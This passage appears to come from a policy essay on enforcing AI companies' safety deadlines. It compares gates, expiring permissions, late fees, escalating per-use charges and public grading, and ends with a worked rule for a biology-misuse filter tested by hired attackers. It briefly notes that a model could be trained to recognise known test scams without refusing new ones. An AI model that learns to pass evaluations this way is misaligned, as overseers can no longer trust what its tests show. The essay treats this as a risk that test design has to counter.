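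Raising the chance of detection is often cheaper than raising the fine. Increasing that chance from 10 to 50 percent cuts the fine needed for the same deterrence by four-fifths. Anyone can see that a company has not published a promised document, but only insiders may know that a monitoring system covers half the traffic it should. SB 53 therefore helps by protecting employees who work on these risks and report violations to the Attorney General. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

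### Six ways to enforce a date

Fines after a lawsuit are only one option. The table describes six others, set up as a government might reasonably run them.

| Design | Who verifies the safeguard | What happens on the day of a miss | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Government testers, or auditors the regulator picks | The model stays unreleased | The regulator, in a public decision |
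| Expiring permission | The same testers, before the permission ends | The company has to withdraw the model | The regulator, by renewing |
| Progress check before release | An auditor who inspects unfinished work | Release waits until the work is under way | The regulator |
| Automatic late fee | An auditor who confirms the delivery date | The company starts to owe a daily sum | The regulator, on appeal |
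| Escalating per-use charge | Testers who sample the model in use | The charge on each use begins or rises | The regulator or legislature, by changing the rate |
| Public grading | An outside panel | Nothing until the next set of grades | Nobody, since nothing is owed |

**Gates** suit harms that nobody can undo, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Voluntary gates used to be common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 8 of 12 companies' policies set conditions for halting a release. But all 12 policies also allowed for revisions, so each company could change its own gate.

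A company facing a legal gate will be tempted to find that its model isn't dangerous enough to need the safeguard, a pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. It could also present a new model as a minor update. SB 53 leaves room for this because each company's framework describes how it decides whether a changed model is different enough to need a new report. The law also doesn't count giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a large customer preview might pass as a test. And a gate on public release doesn't cover models the company uses internally, so the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use matter.

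**Expiring permission** lets the company release now, but only until a set date. This works well when engineers need real traffic to finish the safeguard and a few months of exposure are tolerable. It also puts the burden of acting on the company. Withdrawing Makena took two and a half years after the FDA proposed it, whereas an expiring permission ends unless the regulator renews it. The company's best defense is to get customers to depend on the model, because few officials will want to switch off a model that hospitals need. A company with a 90-day permission could also replace the model on day 89 and claim another 90 days, so the deadline should be tied to the missing safeguard and not the model's name. Expiry is useless for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies.

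**A progress check** tests whether the company has really begun work on the safeguard, as the FDA may now do with confirmatory trials. It suits safeguards that will take a year or more and harms that build up slowly, such as people coming to rely on a chatbot that gives poor advice. A company can pass with a small team and a prototype, release its product, and then move the team elsewhere. An auditor should therefore check staffing and computing power again after the release.

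**Automatic late fees** are best for documents, audits and reporting systems, which have clear delivery dates and seldom cause lasting harm by being a few weeks late. The RAISE Act has a fee of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), but it applies to companies that fail to file a statement of their ownership and contacts, or to correct false information in it. The fee also isn't automatic, because it requires a hearing first. A full year of the fee would equal about ten minutes of Anthropic's early-2026 revenue. Even with a much larger fee, companies could meet the deadline by delivering something with little substance, so the regulator has to define an acceptable document in advance.

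**An escalating charge** on each use resembles the penalty on dirty truck engines. It suits frequent, small harms that testers can measure, such as a model that helps with fraud. Suppose the standard lets a model assist with 1 in 1,000 test scams, but a company's model assists with 5 in 1,000. The company might owe 10 cents per 1,000 conversations for each of the 4 excess failures, or 40 cents per 1,000 conversations. With a billion conversations a day, that is $400,000 a day. If the rate doubled every three months, the company would owe $6.4 million a day after a year. It could try to lower the bill by training the model to recognize the test scams without making it better at refusing new ones. Testers should therefore keep changing the scams and run them on the product that customers use.

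**Public grading** costs little and needs no new law, so it is useful while nobody agrees on what to require. The Future of Life Institute has seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral, which came last, could still sell its models as before. The institute collected evidence until June 3 and publishes twice a year, so a date missed on June 4 might not affect a grade for six months. Companies can also improve their grades by publishing more about what they already do. Only five of the nine answered the institute's survey.

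These designs work better together, because a gate doesn't determine who pays for late paperwork, and a late fee is more credible when an auditor has already seen the prototype.

### Why irreversible harms need gates

A fee lets the company decide whether to release a model before its safeguard is ready. This is an advantage when the harms are recoverable, because the company knows better than the regulator what the release is worth. Suppose a release is worth $5 million a day to the company and its customers, and the missing safeguard lets through scams that cost the public $1 million a day. If the fee is $1 million a day, the company will release the model and pay, and the government can compensate the victims. If losses turn out to be $8 million a day, the regulator will see this within weeks and can raise the fee.

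Suppose the missing safeguard creates a small daily chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is still $1 million a day. If it is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million a day, and a $1 million fee is far too low. No current test can distinguish between these two probabilities, and there might be no clear evidence until the disaster happens.

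A gate doesn't require such a precise estimate. In this example, keeping the model back loses $4 million a day if the lower probability is right, while releasing it loses $95 million a day if the higher one is right. The regulator should therefore hold the model back if there is more than about a 4 percent chance that the higher figure is correct:

4 / (4 + 95) = 4.04 percent

A company also can't pay more than it is worth. A company worth $700 billion can't fully compensate the victims of a $1 trillion disaster, and threatening it with a penalty above $700 billion adds no deterrence. If the company goes bankrupt, the public bears the remaining losses.

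A gate is an expensive way to prevent modest harm. Holding back the model with the scam problem would have cost $4 million a day, and officials who know this may give in, as they did with Chrysler. Many harms also fall between the two kinds. A company can restore a hacked website from a backup, but nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. For hacking safeguards, a fee makes sense when the model can only carry out small attacks, and a gate makes sense when it could shut down a power grid.

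### Objections

Delaying a useful model deprives people of its benefits. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them, so a delay might leave computers less safe. The regulator can reduce this harm by holding back only the dangerous part, or by giving vetted users the whole model first. Vetted access won't help a small hospital that isn't on the list, and the regulator should count such losses when it decides how long a release can be delayed.

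Companies also say that waiting only helps less careful rivals abroad. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that it would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together. A domestic rule can at least cover every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based, as the RAISE Act does for any large model deployed in New York. Such a rule can't stop a foreign company from developing a stronger model for its own market. But if the late safeguard is security for model weights, waiting may help the company keep its lead, since a rival could otherwise steal the model. For other safeguards, a gate of a few weeks is much easier to defend than one of a year.

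Another worry is that the tests are immature. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe methods, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to choose good ones. Gallagher largely agrees about lawmakers, but thinks somebody other than the companies should write the standards. One model is American accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules and the SEC oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop the methods. In the meantime, the weakness of a test is a poor reason to allow a model's release, because the company's assurance that its safeguard works usually rests on the same kind of test.

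Regulators may also be unable to judge whether a safeguard is ready, as the FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX's software suggests. But a regulator can learn that hired attackers got past a filter without understanding how the filter works. It is harder to find attackers and auditors who are both skilled and independent. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The New York bill on verification likewise defines a verifier as someone the developer engages (New York State Senate). An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for the regulator to choose the auditor and for the company to pay.

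The most serious objection to enforcement may be that it leads companies to promise less. SB 53 already encourages this to some extent, because a company can violate only the framework it wrote. Minimum standards would help, and so would making a promised date a condition of something the company wants, such as releasing a model. The company might choose a very late date, but the limits on its model would then last longer too. Regulators should also leave room for goals that carry no penalty. Anthropic would be unlikely to publish its Roadmap if each missed target cost it $2 million a day, and outsiders would know less as a result.

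### A rule for one safeguard

Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It already has a crude filter that blocks nearly all detailed biology questions, including harmless ones from students and doctors. It promises that within 90 days it will have a filter that blocks only dangerous requests. The model runs on the company's own computers, so outsiders can't remove the filter.

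The regulator lets the company release the model, but the crude filter must stay on until the precise filter passes its test. Until then, a short list of vetted laboratories can use the model for biology, and the company keeps records of what they ask.

| Day | What the company has to show | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The crude filter withstands outside attackers, and the regulator has approved the final test | The model stays unreleased |
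| 30 | A working prototype, with staff and computing power assigned to it | A daily fee begins, and no more laboratories can join |
| 60 | Results from outside attackers who tried the precise filter on this model | The same |
| 90 | The precise filter passes the final test | The crude filter stays on, and the daily fee begins |
| 270 | The same | The laboratories lose access, and the company has to apply again |

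In the final test, attackers chosen by the regulator make 300 separate attempts to get dangerous help, and none may succeed. If one attempt in 100 would really get through, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 would be:

0.99^300 = 4.9 percent

A filter that passes the 300-attempt test probably lets through fewer than 1 attempt in 100. The test is a minimum standard, since real attackers learn from each attempt and may try far more than 300 times. The testers should also send harmless questions, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

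The fee is 0.01 percent of the company's annual revenue for each day that the evidence or the filter is late. A company with revenue of $20 billion would owe $2 million a day. Over a year, the fee would cancel a gain of up to 3.65 percent of revenue if the company were certain to pay. Payment should be nearly certain, since the regulator set the dates and will know whether the evidence arrived. The fee can be lower than the earlier arithmetic suggests because the crude filter, which stays on even if the company pays, already removes part of the gain.

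The regulator should expect to need these limits for much longer than 90 days. In the made-up reference class used to illustrate the discount, about a third of safeguards were still missing on day 270, and most of those would never arrive. That is why the vetted laboratories' access ends on day 270. If officials are unwilling to keep the crude filter on for a year, they should refuse the release on day 0.

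The company can ask for one extension of up to 30 days. It must apply by day 75, have met both checkpoints, and document a cause outside its control. A testing team that canceled would qualify, but moving engineers to another project would not. Someone with no stake in the delay must confirm the cause. The extension suspends only the fee, and the regulator publishes its reasons. The public record keeps the original date so that the next forecast about this company starts from what it first promised.

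The rule has to cover every product that uses the model, or the company could offer biology help through another app. If the company upgrades the model, whichever filter is in use has to pass the test again on the new version before customers get it. This might slow upgrades, and the company will complain that it is paying for the same test several times. It could avoid most of that by finishing the filter before the next upgrade.
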